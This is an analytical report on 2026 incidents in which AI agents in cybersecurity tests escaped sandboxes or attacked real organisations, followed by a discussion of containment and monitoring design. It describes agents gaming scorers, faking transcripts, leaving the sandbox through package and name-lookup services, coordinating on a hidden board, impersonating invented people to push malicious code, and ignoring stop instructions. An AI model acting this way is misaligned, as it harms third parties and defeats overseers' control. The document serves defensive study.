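Many of the tasks may have no proper solution. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by ExploitGym's developers that agents can't exploit 30–40% of the target programs through the intended vulnerability. An agent can still pass such a task if it gets the flag another way and nobody checks how, which may be why OpenAI's models had failed on only 22% of the tasks.

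Agents on the board worked out within hours how to generate the flags from public information. They avoided relying on this method because they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected a scorer to check their transcripts. OpenAI's version of the test did not include this check, so the agents could have passed immediately with those flags, and their attack on Hugging Face did not raise their scores.

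The accounts differ on why the agents targeted Hugging Face. In a timeline quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, the company inferred that the agents expected to find test material there, including reference solutions. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. Their explanation has better support because they could read the agents' reasoning, while Hugging Face had to infer the motive from the agents' actions. In both accounts the agents were trying to cheat on a test, and nothing suggests that leaving the sandbox was a goal in itself.

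Training had prepared the agents for this. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and some of its training tasks had rewarded breaking the rules. In one task, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the interface didn't allow this. The agent found that its browser had administrator rights, used them to change the time and received the reward. In a later review, OpenAI found that this kind of probing increased during one of the training runs that produced the model.

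The agents also influenced each other. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined in. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, and OpenAI quotes one that called it "arguably unauthorized" in its reasoning. Another paused before running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, and a different agent then posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline.

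### Which controls failed

Some of the agents' steps required only a route they were allowed to use, while others depended on flaws in Artifactory or in the barrier around a container, so no single kind of fix could have prevented them all.

| Date | What agents did | Way of failing |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Left notes for each other in Artifactory | Permitted route put to another use |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through Artifactory | Flaw in a service they had permission to use |
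| 26 May | Built a relay through WebCache | Permitted route put to another use |
| 26 June | Became administrators of Artifactory | Zero-day in the same service |
| 8 July | Started a new board using folder names | Permitted route put to another use |
| 8–9 July | Regained internet access | Further flaws in Artifactory |
| 9 July | Took control of the virtual machine around a container | Flaw or misconfiguration in the container's barrier |
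| 19 July | Escaped from a container to the machine beneath it | Known kernel flaw that nobody had patched |

No agent needed to persuade a person. Misconfiguration played a smaller part, although what counts as misconfiguration is partly a matter of judgement. The agents only needed to download packages, so we could call their ability to write to Artifactory in May an excessive privilege. That explanation fits the July board less well, because Wijk and colleagues say the agents could create folders with the minimal permissions needed to install packages.

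The July repair fixed particular flaws, but containers running untrusted agents could still send requests to Artifactory, a complex program with its own internet connection. That arrangement had made the flaws dangerous. Keeping agents offline depended on Artifactory, so it was part of the trusted computing base, but its developers had written it to distribute packages, not to contain agents that were searching it for weaknesses. After the attack, OpenAI removed it from the research sandboxes.

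The board also undid much of the benefit of giving every run a fresh container, because an agent could post a stolen password or a working technique before its run ended and another agent could use it. On 19 July, agents running a different model regained administrator access to Artifactory with keys and code that earlier agents had left in its storage.

The outbound network controls stopped the direct connection on 9 July, even though the agent already controlled the virtual machine. Layers of containment are supposed to be independent in this way, but the agent had another route out that didn't require getting past those controls.

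### What people saw

OpenAI's staff had several chances to recognise the problem earlier. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the board and noticed forbidden internet access. In late June, responders identified both the board and how agents were using Artifactory to reach other systems. Yet according to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July outage either didn't know about the board or didn't grasp its significance. They dealt with a compromised server and let the tests resume.

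On 27 June, the monitoring tool raised the alarm and the responders found the right cause, but OpenAI let the run continue. That decision doesn't fit any of the four ways of failing. Stopping the run might not have prevented the July attack, since other runs could have found the same flaws, but it would have given OpenAI a reason to investigate the board ten days before it restarted the tests.

After the restart, the agents first regained internet access more than eleven days before the alert of 19 July. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI already knew about this incident when it improved the monitoring, so detecting it is an easy test. An earlier warning also helps only if somebody acts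 on it, and the June alert came two weeks before the breach.

Hoping to fool the scorer, the agents also developed a way to make a transcript show one command while the system ran another. Wijk and colleagues found clear signs of this in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. All the cases they found were small trials and easy to spot, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones. OpenAI says no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors read. The sandbox had therefore failed at two of its tasks, stopping agents from acting outside it and keeping information in. It was less clear whether it had failed at the third, keeping observations trustworthy.

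### Tests without the usual safeguards

OpenAI ran these tests without the classifiers that block dangerous cyber activity in its products, to measure the models' maximum capabilities. The agents also lacked the instructions and automatic review that OpenAI provides with its coding product, Codex. In preliminary experiments after the attack, adding the Codex software and instructions cut the models' tendency to compromise systems outside their task by more than 99%.

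If a hundredfold reduction had applied evenly in July, about seven agents would have joined the attack instead of 700. Seven would have been much less likely to complete such a long operation, but some important steps, such as finding the 14 credentials, took only one agent. OpenAI also ran the experiments itself and designed them after it knew what had gone wrong.

The case is therefore weak evidence about how often agents in ordinary products would act similarly. It is much better evidence about laboratories' test environments, where developers regularly turn off the other safeguards and rely on the sandbox alone. It also shows that a model can try to get out without being asked, which the escape tests couldn't show. However, the agents had been told to attack a program, so they were already looking for weaknesses.

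One attack can't establish a failure rate, and this one doesn't show that a sandbox without a shared, internet-connected service would have failed. The circumstances weren't especially rare in this environment, though OpenAI calls them a "rare and unexpected confluence" of impossible tasks, persistence and messages from other agents. More than a fifth of the tasks had never been solved, OpenAI had trained the main model to persist, and the agents rebuilt their board within days of losing it.

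### A second route, in September

With Artifactory removed, other services could still carry traffic out. On 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a filter on name lookups and sent queries to an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported. OpenAI stopped the run.

A name lookup converts the name of a website or other service into the numerical address computers use to contact it. Much ordinary software fails without lookups, so operators may allow them even when they block web pages. A lookup can pass through several servers before it reaches one controlled by the owner of the name. A sandboxed program can therefore send the owner a message in the name it looks up and receive a reply in the answer.

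Like Artifactory, the lookup service had a legitimate purpose and a connection outside the sandbox. OpenAI had installed a filter on it, so it had evidently seen some risk. If the filter had a bug, the incident also involved a flaw in the barrier. If the filter worked as designed but allowed lookups that could carry messages, the designers had misjudged what the permitted service could do.

The same problem can arise in a much simpler sandbox. The billing company's allowlist contains only the package registry, but the container may have to look up the registry's address before it can connect. If those lookups go to an outside server, they give the agent a second route out that isn't on the list.

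## Tests in which models could already reach the internet

The agents that attacked Hugging Face had to get past several controls to reach the internet. After OpenAI disclosed that attack on 21 July 2026, Anthropic searched its own cybersecurity tests for similar incidents. It found that Claude models had broken into real organisations without getting past any such controls, because the machines they were using were already online.

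Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, a model had gained access to real systems belonging to three organisations. All six were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden flag. The environments came from Irregular, a security company that tests models for several developers. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation and had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. Neither knew until the review.

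Anthropic began the review and stopped all its cyber tests on 23 July, and identified the three incidents the next day. By the time it published, it had contacted two of the victims, and neither had noticed the intrusion. The models had used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, so these cases provide little evidence of how they would perform against a well-defended system. None of this was an escape, because the internet connection was already open, but some of the press coverage missed this distinction. Republic World called another incident at Irregular an "AI Breakout" in the headline of *Google Gemini Hacked 3 Companies in Cybersecurity Test*.

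### What each model did when its target looked real

The three incidents involved three different models, and Anthropic could read the reasoning that each one wrote as it worked.

Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company that shared its name with a real website. In four runs it had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company online and attacked that instead. It extracted login credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data. In all four it eventually recognised that the system was real, but it did not stop for that reason in any of them. In two it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

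Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for the programming language Python, expecting the fictional company's computers to install it. Early in the run, it wrote that doing this on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay", but it then convinced itself that the registry was simulated. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. When automated scanners began installing it, Mythos 5 took them for scripted characters in the exercise. One of the 15 systems was a security company's malware scanner, and Mythos 5 used credentials from it to get further into the security company's systems.

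An internal research model couldn't reach its intended target, so it scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. Later in the run, it noticed that the machine belonged to a cloud account unconnected to the exercise. It concluded that the target was real and stopped without prompting.

The model that stopped was the newest of the three. Anthropic says this is consistent with more advanced models responding better, but warns that the incidents were not a controlled comparison. The models also saw different clues. An unrelated cloud account is fairly clear evidence that a target is real, and Mythos 5 might have stopped too if it had found one. The internal model had also broken into a stranger's system before it reconsidered.

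### Mistaking the real world for a simulation

Instead of recognising a test, as in the experiments on evaluation awareness, these models took real systems for part of one.

At first this inference was reasonable, because a model with no internet access can reach only what is part of the exercise. Test designers also include realistic details, so a convincing company website is weak evidence that the company exists.

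A model that has been falsely told it is in a simulation may keep believing this even after seeing evidence that it is on the real internet. Suppose it starts out 99.9% sure that it is in a simulation, and then sees a clue that is ten times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. It should still be about 99% sure. Three independent clues of that strength would bring the odds to about even. These numbers are invented, but they show that a model could reason correctly from its operators' false statement and still attack a real company for some time.

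Mythos 5 reasoned less well. It didn't recognise the authorities that had issued the websites' genuine security certificates, and treated this as a sign of fakery. It also took the correct year on the systems' clocks, 2026, as proof that somebody had staged the environment, possibly because its training data ended earlier. It never reconsidered this conclusion.

The news aggregator Ground News's summary of the later investigations lists two recurring problems: biased reasoning about signs of live internet access, and recklessness. Recklessness can cause harm even when the reasoning is unbiased. A model that correctly puts the chance of a real victim at 1% still has a good reason to stop, because any harm would fall on the victim.

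Opus 4.7's behaviour suggests that correcting the belief about the simulation would not always be enough. In two runs, the model knew the company was real and assumed it was allowed to attack the company. Anthropic thinks Claude would probably not have gone online if the instructions had clearly stated which systems were in scope.

### One supplier, four developers

Three other developers disclosed similar incidents in Irregular's tests. On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) reported that one of its models had exploited a real website whose address matched the name of a fictional target, then found and used credentials for operating the site. OpenAI, too, had told its models that they had no internet access. It stressed that the case was separate from the Hugging Face attack.

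Meta disclosed its case the next day without naming the model. SiliconANGLE's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 hacked an external organization during cybersecurity test* (2026) cites a report by The Information that identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1. In a letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned the company's sandboxing, its detection of unusual behaviour and how it authorises tests with reduced safeguards.

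Google confirmed on 18 September, after a report in the *Wall Street Journal*, that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a test in May. According to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*, one company had the same name as the test's fictional target, and Gemini entered its system by guessing a password. Gemini's web searches for that name also led to public repositories containing other companies' credentials, which it used to enter the other two systems.

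Google said that Gemini stopped each time. TelecomTalk's *Google Gemini Hacked Three Companies During a Cybersecurity Test* refers to reports that it stopped because it recognised the companies as real, but Google's published statement doesn't give that reason. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) says Google saw no need to announce the incidents because its safety checks had worked as intended. That overstates how well the checks worked, since they took effect only after the model had entered somebody else's system.

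All four developers had relied on the same company, Irregular, and had the same gap. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, reports that Irregular told them about it in late July, but the public learned of it in stages, with Google's case last.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* gives the supplier's account. In the test it describes, a model played the assistant of a malicious employee trying to get data from a medium-sized company. Irregular's engineers invented the company's name without noticing that it matched a real domain. They gave the models the internal addresses of the simulated target, and nearly all runs stayed inside the simulation. Incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Irregular also says that the real site lacked several common protections, so most leading models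 could easily have exploited it.

Irregular describes the disclosures as one underlying issue from "a single evaluation scenario", but Anthropic reports that each of the three incidents came from a different scenario. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over 'spin' in AI hacking postmortem*, Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, similarly objected that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident", and complained that outsiders could not check anything in the post. Irregular did not give a total number of incidents. It said it had waited for all the relevant customers to comment publicly, but it published weeks before Google did.

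### When the connection is deliberate

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs between 25 and 28 July, in which seven models tried to break through simulated company networks. AISI gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would, and it switched off the models' cyber classifiers. Virtual machines separated the agents from AISI's other systems, and no agent tried to break out of the virtual machines.

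AISI found 19 actions that went beyond the test's scope, spread across 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35. The other five models took none in their 44 combined runs. These numbers don't give reliable failure rates for each model, because most of the actions were part of one long effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, and later agents found and reused accounts that earlier ones had left behind.

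That agent searched the internet for words related to its task and found a public software project, which it seems to have wrongly connected with the exercise. It proposed a change to the project that contained malicious code. It then invented several people, wrote to the project's maintainers under their names and used a second account to endorse the change. When someone publicly warned that the code was malware, the agent denied it and planned a supporting comment from the second account. According to AISI's summary of its reasoning, which Willison (2026) reproduces, it would delay the comment "so it reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated". A maintainer recognised the deception and refused the code.

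AISI discovered the activity on 28 July, when a general security monitor detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI stopped all the runs within about an hour. It had no monitor for watching the agents as they worked. AISI found no resulting harm, but says only human vigilance prevented it in several cases.

GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions were less elaborate. According to OpenAI's account of the AISI tests, the model used an access token that another developer's agent had left in public, and registered accounts with outside services. It also made a server in its test environment reachable from the internet, with attack code on it. The setup didn't work, and AISI found no sign that any real system had contacted the server.

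The agents' behaviour is harder to explain here than in Irregular's tests by a mistaken belief that they were in a simulation. AISI can't tell exactly when the agents thought they were acting in the real world, but it had not told them that they were offline. Its instructions also listed the networks the agents could attack and named several systems that were out of scope, though they didn't explain how the agents could use the internet. AISI's experience therefore casts some doubt on Anthropic's hope that clearer instructions would be a simple fix. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible by legitimate means, but agents also went out of scope in runs where they had what they needed to solve it properly.

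Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with an open internet connection and no classifiers attacked real targets. AISI had opened the connection for another purpose. The configuration explains how the attacks were possible, but 112 other runs stayed within scope.

### Further cases in the autumn

Anthropic's first review relied on AI agents to search the transcripts, and the agents missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found these runs in August while preparing material for METR's independent investigation. They included a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic disclosed it in September and widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity.

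In October it reported misuse of live websites in tests and in its own internal work. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic restricts Claude AI internet access after bypassing safeguards* describes several examples:

- Claude Mythos Preview met an error in a university's online analysis tool, found a flaw in it and ran commands on the university's server.
- Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an online form after Anthropic had told it to stop before that step.
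- In another run, a model sent the police a tip containing invented information. The recipient's system marked it as spam, and nobody forwarded it.
- Some models used link-shortening services to get around limits in their web-access tools.

Anthropic considers these cases much less serious than the earlier break-ins. They are still informative because ordinary web tasks gave the models no reason to think they were supposed to attack anyone. Some of Anthropic's training environments had rewarded models for working around tool restrictions, and the company is now repairing or removing those environments.

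*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has cut live web access for its internal evaluations. The company plans to keep the restrictions until it can show that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. Its new blocking tools stopped every reported case in Anthropic's tests, but its engineers already knew what those cases looked like.

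In November the state of California sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the attorney general alleged the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". The alleged total doesn't distinguish incidents in which models already had internet access from those in which they broke through a barrier.

### Were these only configuration errors?

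Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed human error and time pressure. In Bloomberg's November article *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames 'Error'*, he says the isolation controls "were not set up as they were intended" and that the models had not subverted any safeguards. Anthropic had similarly called its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

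If this is right, the cases at Irregular aren't evidence that a model can break through a working barrier. They also don't support Chalmers's argument that a useful system must leak, since a properly closed connection would have kept these models off the internet.

They do bear on whether operators can know that a sandbox is holding. Anthropic believed the machines were offline because it believed Irregular had set them up that way, but nobody had adequately checked Irregular's work. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* points out that a contract can define the scope of a test correctly even when the test environment is set up incorrectly. It recommends recording the configuration of each run so that customers can later find out whether a mistake affected them.

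Reading transcripts is a poor way to find an open connection. A reviewer who picked 1,000 of Anthropic's 141,006 transcripts at random would have had about a 4% chance of including any of the six break-ins. Automatic monitoring is also difficult because, as Irregular says, the logs of a hacking test are full of attacks that the model is supposed to make. The connection was open in the affected runs whether or not the model used it, so a program that tried to contact an outside address from inside the test machine before the model started could have found it immediately.

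The regress of checks can therefore stop with fairly little effort in this case, although the program would have to try every route. A program that requested only web pages would miss an open path through name lookups, like the one an OpenAI agent used in September. Operators would also have to repeat the check whenever somebody changed the environment.

All four developers used the same supplier, so one fault there could cause failures for all of them, much as one stolen password can defeat every layer of a sandbox. They therefore can't treat each other's clean results as independent reassurance.

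A shared supplier can also spread a warning quickly. Anthropic notified Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular notified OpenAI two days later. If each developer had used a different company, Anthropic's discovery would have given the others a reason to check their tests, but it would not have shown them where the fault was.

AISI deliberately left the internet connection open in its runs, so they can't be defended as cases where somebody forgot to close it. Both AISI and Irregular maintain that some realistic tests need controlled internet access. AISI says it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and was too slow to reconsider as models became more capable. It now requires a specific justification for internet access and is building finer network controls and monitors that can block an agent's actions during a run.

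## What containment can guarantee in practice, and the dispute over relying on it

AISI's rule that internet access needs a specific justification is one of many changes that testers and developers made in 2026. The two fullest accounts of current practice cover different settings. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May before the company knew about its own testing incidents, describes the sandboxes around agents that customers use. OpenAI's August report on the Hugging Face attack ends with a plan for the company's research systems, where models often run without the safeguards that protect customers. OpenAI has since added to the plan several times.

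### Guarantees, bounds and likelihoods

A guarantee rules an outcome out as long as its assumptions hold. If a machine has no network hardware, no program on it, however capable, can send a packet over a network. A bound lets something happen but limits how much, as when an oracle's answers release at most twenty bits. Other measures, such as monitoring that catches most attempts, only make a bad outcome less likely.

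Anthropic similarly distinguishes how likely a failure is from its "blast radius", meaning how much damage it could do. Training and classifiers make failures less likely, while the sandbox limits the damage. Anthropic recommends designing the sandbox first, because the sandbox's limits still apply when the other defences miss something.

An attack's likelihood of success is easy to misread because it depends on the number of attempts. In one benchmark, attackers tried to hijack Claude Opus 4.7 with malicious instructions hidden in material it read. They succeeded in about 0.1% of single attempts, but in 5–6% of cases when they could adapt over 100 attempts.

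Claude Code's auto mode, in which a classifier approves commands in the user's place, stops about 83% of actions that go further than they should. If an agent makes ten such attempts and the classifier's mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.83¹⁰, or about 84%. If the operator ends the run at the first blocked attempt, that chance falls to about 17%.

A classifier can also block an attempt to stop an attack. The security researcher Johann Rehberger says an attack he reported gets past auto mode 80% of the time. Willison notes that in a few runs, Claude detected the malicious program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the command.

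The strength of a guarantee depends partly on who can undo it. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, by the chief executive of the software company Coder, describes a scale for grading restrictions. A program can ignore the weakest kind. It can't get around the next kind, but an operator could change the setting. Above that are restrictions that the kernel enforces and nobody can lift once they apply. The top grade is for structural limits. A virtual machine usually lacks a network card because of a hypervisor setting, which an engineer could change by mistake, but if the computer itself has no card, there is no setting that could give it one.

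### What one run can reach

Developers start by giving each run its own environment. When Claude runs code for a claude.ai user, it works in a container on Anthropic's servers, and the files last only for that session. OpenAI now requires high-risk or untrusted code to run inside a virtual machine.

Starting each run in a fresh environment keeps files from passing between runs, provided nothing else carries them over. OpenAI's agents had separate containers in July but left each other notes in a shared package service. Many agents in ordinary products have a similar gap because they keep a memory between sessions. Anthropic warns that a malicious instruction saved in that memory returns every time the agent starts, so a new container wouldn't remove it.

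Operators therefore also have to remove services where agents from different runs can write. OpenAI took the package service out of its research sandboxes and is isolating, restricting or replacing the services its agents can still reach. The hard part is finding every place where an agent can write, since in July agents could use even folder names for this.

Credentials, such as passwords and keys, determine what an agent can do with a service it can reach. In Cowork, the user's credentials stay outside the virtual machine. The machine receives a token with limited permissions for that session, and cancelling the token leaves the user's credentials intact. OpenAI has cut back standing privileges, permissions that accounts hold permanently, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

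A sandbox can keep an agent away from a service, but narrow permissions must also limit what the agent may do within the services it can use, and that requires a separate set of rules. CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security, gives the example of an agent whose permissions specified which service it could call but not whose reservation it could act on.

Restricting outbound network traffic has proved difficult. In July, OpenAI's containers had no direct internet connection, but they could reach a service that had one. The August plan therefore bars high-risk workloads from reaching the internet indirectly too. It puts one set of network controls at the sandbox and an independent set around the whole cluster of computers, and aims to stop a compromised program or service from changing either.

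For training, OpenAI also built an "offline world" of stored and indexed web pages, where models can practise browsing without accessing live sites (Engadget, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). On 20 September a model got out through a misconfiguration in the name-lookup system. OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models and resumed on 1 October after strengthening the containment.

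Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI has kept several connections for metrics, logging and authentication. OpenAI then told teams of agents to attack the system so that its engineers could fix the flaws the agents found. Nearly all of these services had flaws that gave the agents limited access to the internet, and OpenAI has since patched the software and tightened the network restrictions.

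In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), OpenAI says the agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors. This claim covers the sandbox and the monitoring together, so it doesn't establish that the sandbox would contain the agents without monitoring.

In the same tests, agents found ways out of virtual machines. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* reports that the agents used hundreds of billions of tokens and that OpenAI sent security fixes to the Linux kernel and several widely used isolation tools. In May, Anthropic had advised developers to rely on mature isolation software because it had held in Anthropic's products, while the company's own allowlist proxy had failed. The advice still makes sense, but it came before GPT-5.6-Cyber got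 out of an ordinary virtual machine. Software's long record against human attackers is weaker evidence of its security now that models can search it for flaws.

Even a perfect barrier can't stop code that runs before the barrier is in place. Anthropic received reports of three vulnerabilities in Claude Code that let an attacker's code run before the user had agreed to trust anything. In the simplest case, Claude Code read settings from a project folder before asking whether the user trusted it.

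Code that an agent writes inside a sandbox can also run outside it later. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends blocking agents from changing any configuration file, wherever it is, because other programs may read the file and run commands from it outside the sandbox.

### Noticing trouble and stopping it

The remaining measures assume that some barrier will fail. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes the monitoring system that OpenAI announced in October. Simple classifiers screen a model's internal activity for warning signs. The system sends the activity they flag, plus a random 5% of what they clear, to a second model, which reads the agent's recent reasoning and actions. If something looks wrong, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened. Training runs of the most advanced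 models go straight to the second model.

OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of finding a concern. It expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. That allows about an hour between detection and a pause, which would be a great improvement on July, when the agents had internet access for more than eleven days before an alert. But a channel carrying one bit per second can send a secret key in four minutes. Help Net Security reports that monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

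OpenAI replayed its July records through the new system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* also reports that the system flagged the September escape within 15 minutes, and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The September result is better evidence because it wasn't a replay, but we can't tell from one success how many attempts the system misses.

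After the June alert, OpenAI's staff let the test continue. The company is now defining which behaviour staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents, and who may pause a run, isolate a system or allow it to restart. In August it was also building a way to stop tests automatically if nobody responds to an alert.

### What each measure leaves open

| Measure | Kind of promise | What it provides | Assumption | What it leaves open |
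|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate environment for each run | Guarantee | Files saved there don't reach the next run | The operator deletes everything, and no memory or shared storage restores it | Anything the agent does during the run |
| No shared writable services | Guarantee | Agents can't leave each other notes in those services | The operator has found every place where an agent can write | Covert channels, and messages that people pass on |
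| Narrow, short-lived credentials | Bound | A stolen credential opens few things for a short time | Services check permissions and expiry dates correctly | Harm within those limits, and credentials found elsewhere |
| Allowlist for egress | Guarantee | Traffic goes only to listed destinations | The proxy works, and there is no way around it | Every function available at a listed destination |
| No network connection | Guarantee | No traffic leaves over a network | The hardware is absent, or the hypervisor enforces the setting | Ordinary output, storage media and persuasion |
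| Stronger virtual machine | Lower likelihood | An escape takes a rarer kind of flaw | The agent doesn't find or already know such a flaw | Zero-days and shared hardware |
| Monitoring | Lower likelihood | Staff learn of many attempts | Misbehaviour leaves signs that the monitor can read | Missed attempts, and harm before the alert |
| Automatic shutdown | Bound | Activity continues for only a limited time after an alert | The alert comes, and the agent can't reach the shutdown control | Earlier harm, and programs already running elsewhere |
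| Incident response | Lower likelihood | Staff are less likely to ignore or misread an alert | They recognise what they see and have authority to act | Harm that nobody can reverse |

An operator can usually establish the assumptions behind a guarantee only with some probability, and those assumptions can stop being true. OpenAI warns that gaps often appear by accident, sometimes through several unrelated changes over days or weeks, and concludes that establishing a guarantee once isn't enough. It plans to have its own agents keep testing whether the most important limits still hold.

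### A coding agent that needs packages

The billing company's agent needs packages from a public registry. The company could run a live package service that fetches each package when the agent requests it, as OpenAI's did. Or its engineers could download and check the packages in advance, then attach them to the agent's virtual machine on a read-only disk. The virtual machine would then need no network connection to install them.

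The live service can leak information even if it has no flaws and allows only downloads. Suppose the registry holds 1,048,576 packages. Choosing one conveys 20 bits to anyone who can see which packages the service requests. A thousand requests could carry 20,000 bits, or 2,500 characters. Limiting the agent to 50 requests would reduce this to 1,000 bits, still enough for a 256-bit key. These totals exclude the timing of the requests, which could carry more information.

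| Question | Live service | Fixed offline copy |
|---|---|---|
| Can the agent use it to reach the internet? | Yes, if it can take control of the service | No, because the copy has no connection |
| Can package requests carry information out? | Yes | No |
| Can agents leave notes in it? | Perhaps, if any part of it accepts writing | No, if the disk is read-only |
| Could it supply a malicious package? | Yes, including one published minutes ago | Yes, if the engineers miss one when they make the copy |
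| Are new packages available? | At once | After the next update |

Waiting before copying new packages gives some protection against malicious ones. The one Claude Mythos 5 published during a test was available for about an hour, so a company that copied only packages at least a week old would not have received it.

With the fixed copy, the company gives up some usefulness. If the engineers update it every 30 days, a security fix waits 15 days on average, unless they add urgent fixes by hand. A copy that seems nearly complete can also often lack a package that a project needs. Suppose a new project needs 200 packages, including dependencies, and each has an independent 0.5% chance of being absent. The chance that at least one is missing is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. The billing software's existing packages are easier to supply because the engineers can copy exactly the ones it already uses.

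A missing package may also encourage the agent to look for another way to get it. OpenAI found that its models probed their surroundings especially often when the tools or internet access they expected weren't available. The company running the sandbox should therefore tell the agent what the copy contains and let it end the task by reporting what is missing. An engineer can then check the package and add it. The agent could still persuade her to add a bad package to the sandbox, but that wouldn't open a connection to the outside.

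For the billing agent, the fixed copy seems clearly better. An agent that tries out new software all day would lose much more with a fixed copy. OpenAI similarly allows live fetching case by case for some research workloads but forbids it for high-risk ones.

In either arrangement, the agent's repaired code still leaves the sandbox, and somebody has to decide whether it is safe to run.

### Were the failures ordinary?

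Some security specialists think the incidents of 2026 had more to do with careless engineering than with AI. The day after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, the security researcher Thomas Ptacek wrote that a freely available model from 2025, with suitable software around it, could do the same in most networks. He thought people were surprised only because they had assumed OpenAI had better sandboxes. Coder's chief executive, whose company has a commercial interest in the question, argues that the incident would have been very different with a properly configured sandbox.

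A good deal of evidence supports this view. In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, the cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) points out that OpenAI ignored the message board in May, then rebuilt the package service in July without fixing a kernel flaw that had been public for weeks. OpenAI itself says that familiar principles, such as granting only necessary permissions and separating systems, are as important as ever. In Irregular's tests, a simple check for an open connection would have revealed the fault.

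But known methods wouldn't have removed every flaw. Ptacek wrote before OpenAI had published its full account, which describes agents finding vulnerabilities that nobody had reported. OpenAI's tests after the September escape found more zero-days, although the company had spent months strengthening the system. Ordinary mistakes may also be hard to prevent in a system that changes every day. According to an October report on OpenAI's offline training, an OpenAI security engineer wrote anonymously in September that training uses many different tools and resources, and that thousands of researchers build, modify and test the environments.

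*OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* notes that the same engineer still considers sandboxing a tractable problem. OpenAI's recent work gives this view some support, since the company removed an entire class of connections once it decided that doing so was worth the drawbacks. In Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026), the computer scientist James Mickens says researchers had foreseen these escapes and had been calling for stronger sandboxes. He also cautions that outsiders can't fully verify what the companies say happened.

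### Can defenders keep up?

Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack, calls securing test environments alone a "losing battle". Because her claim is about relying on that measure alone, someone who accepts it can still favour better sandboxes.

The best argument for her conclusion is that developers have to contain each new model before they know what it can do. GPT-5.6 Sol never got through AISI's hardest simulated network, but its successor succeeded in every run it completed. TechCentral.ie reports that OpenAI has acknowledged that more powerful models may find weaknesses nobody knows about. Developers also keep adding connections and tools because they want the models to learn to use them.

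Defenders have some advantages. They can use the same models to search for flaws, and give them the source code and as much computing power as their budget allows. They can also remove a service instead of trying to fix every flaw in it. A more capable model may find another flaw in a hypervisor, but it can't use a network card if the machine doesn't have one. Defenders are therefore at much less of a disadvantage when they can do without a connection than when they have to defend a complicated one.

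The former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler told *Fortune* that cutting data centres off from the internet would practically require research teams to move into them, in Iowa or elsewhere. He doubted that the safety benefit would justify this burden for a company acting alone. OpenAI's offline world is a compromise in which models lose live access but some supporting services stay connected.

OpenAI says both security and alignment failed in July, and it drew lessons about both in its August report. In November, it wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that the attack showed "why we should not rely on sandboxing alone". The company relies more on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it knows less about a model's alignment, and more on alignment and other controls once the model has wider access.

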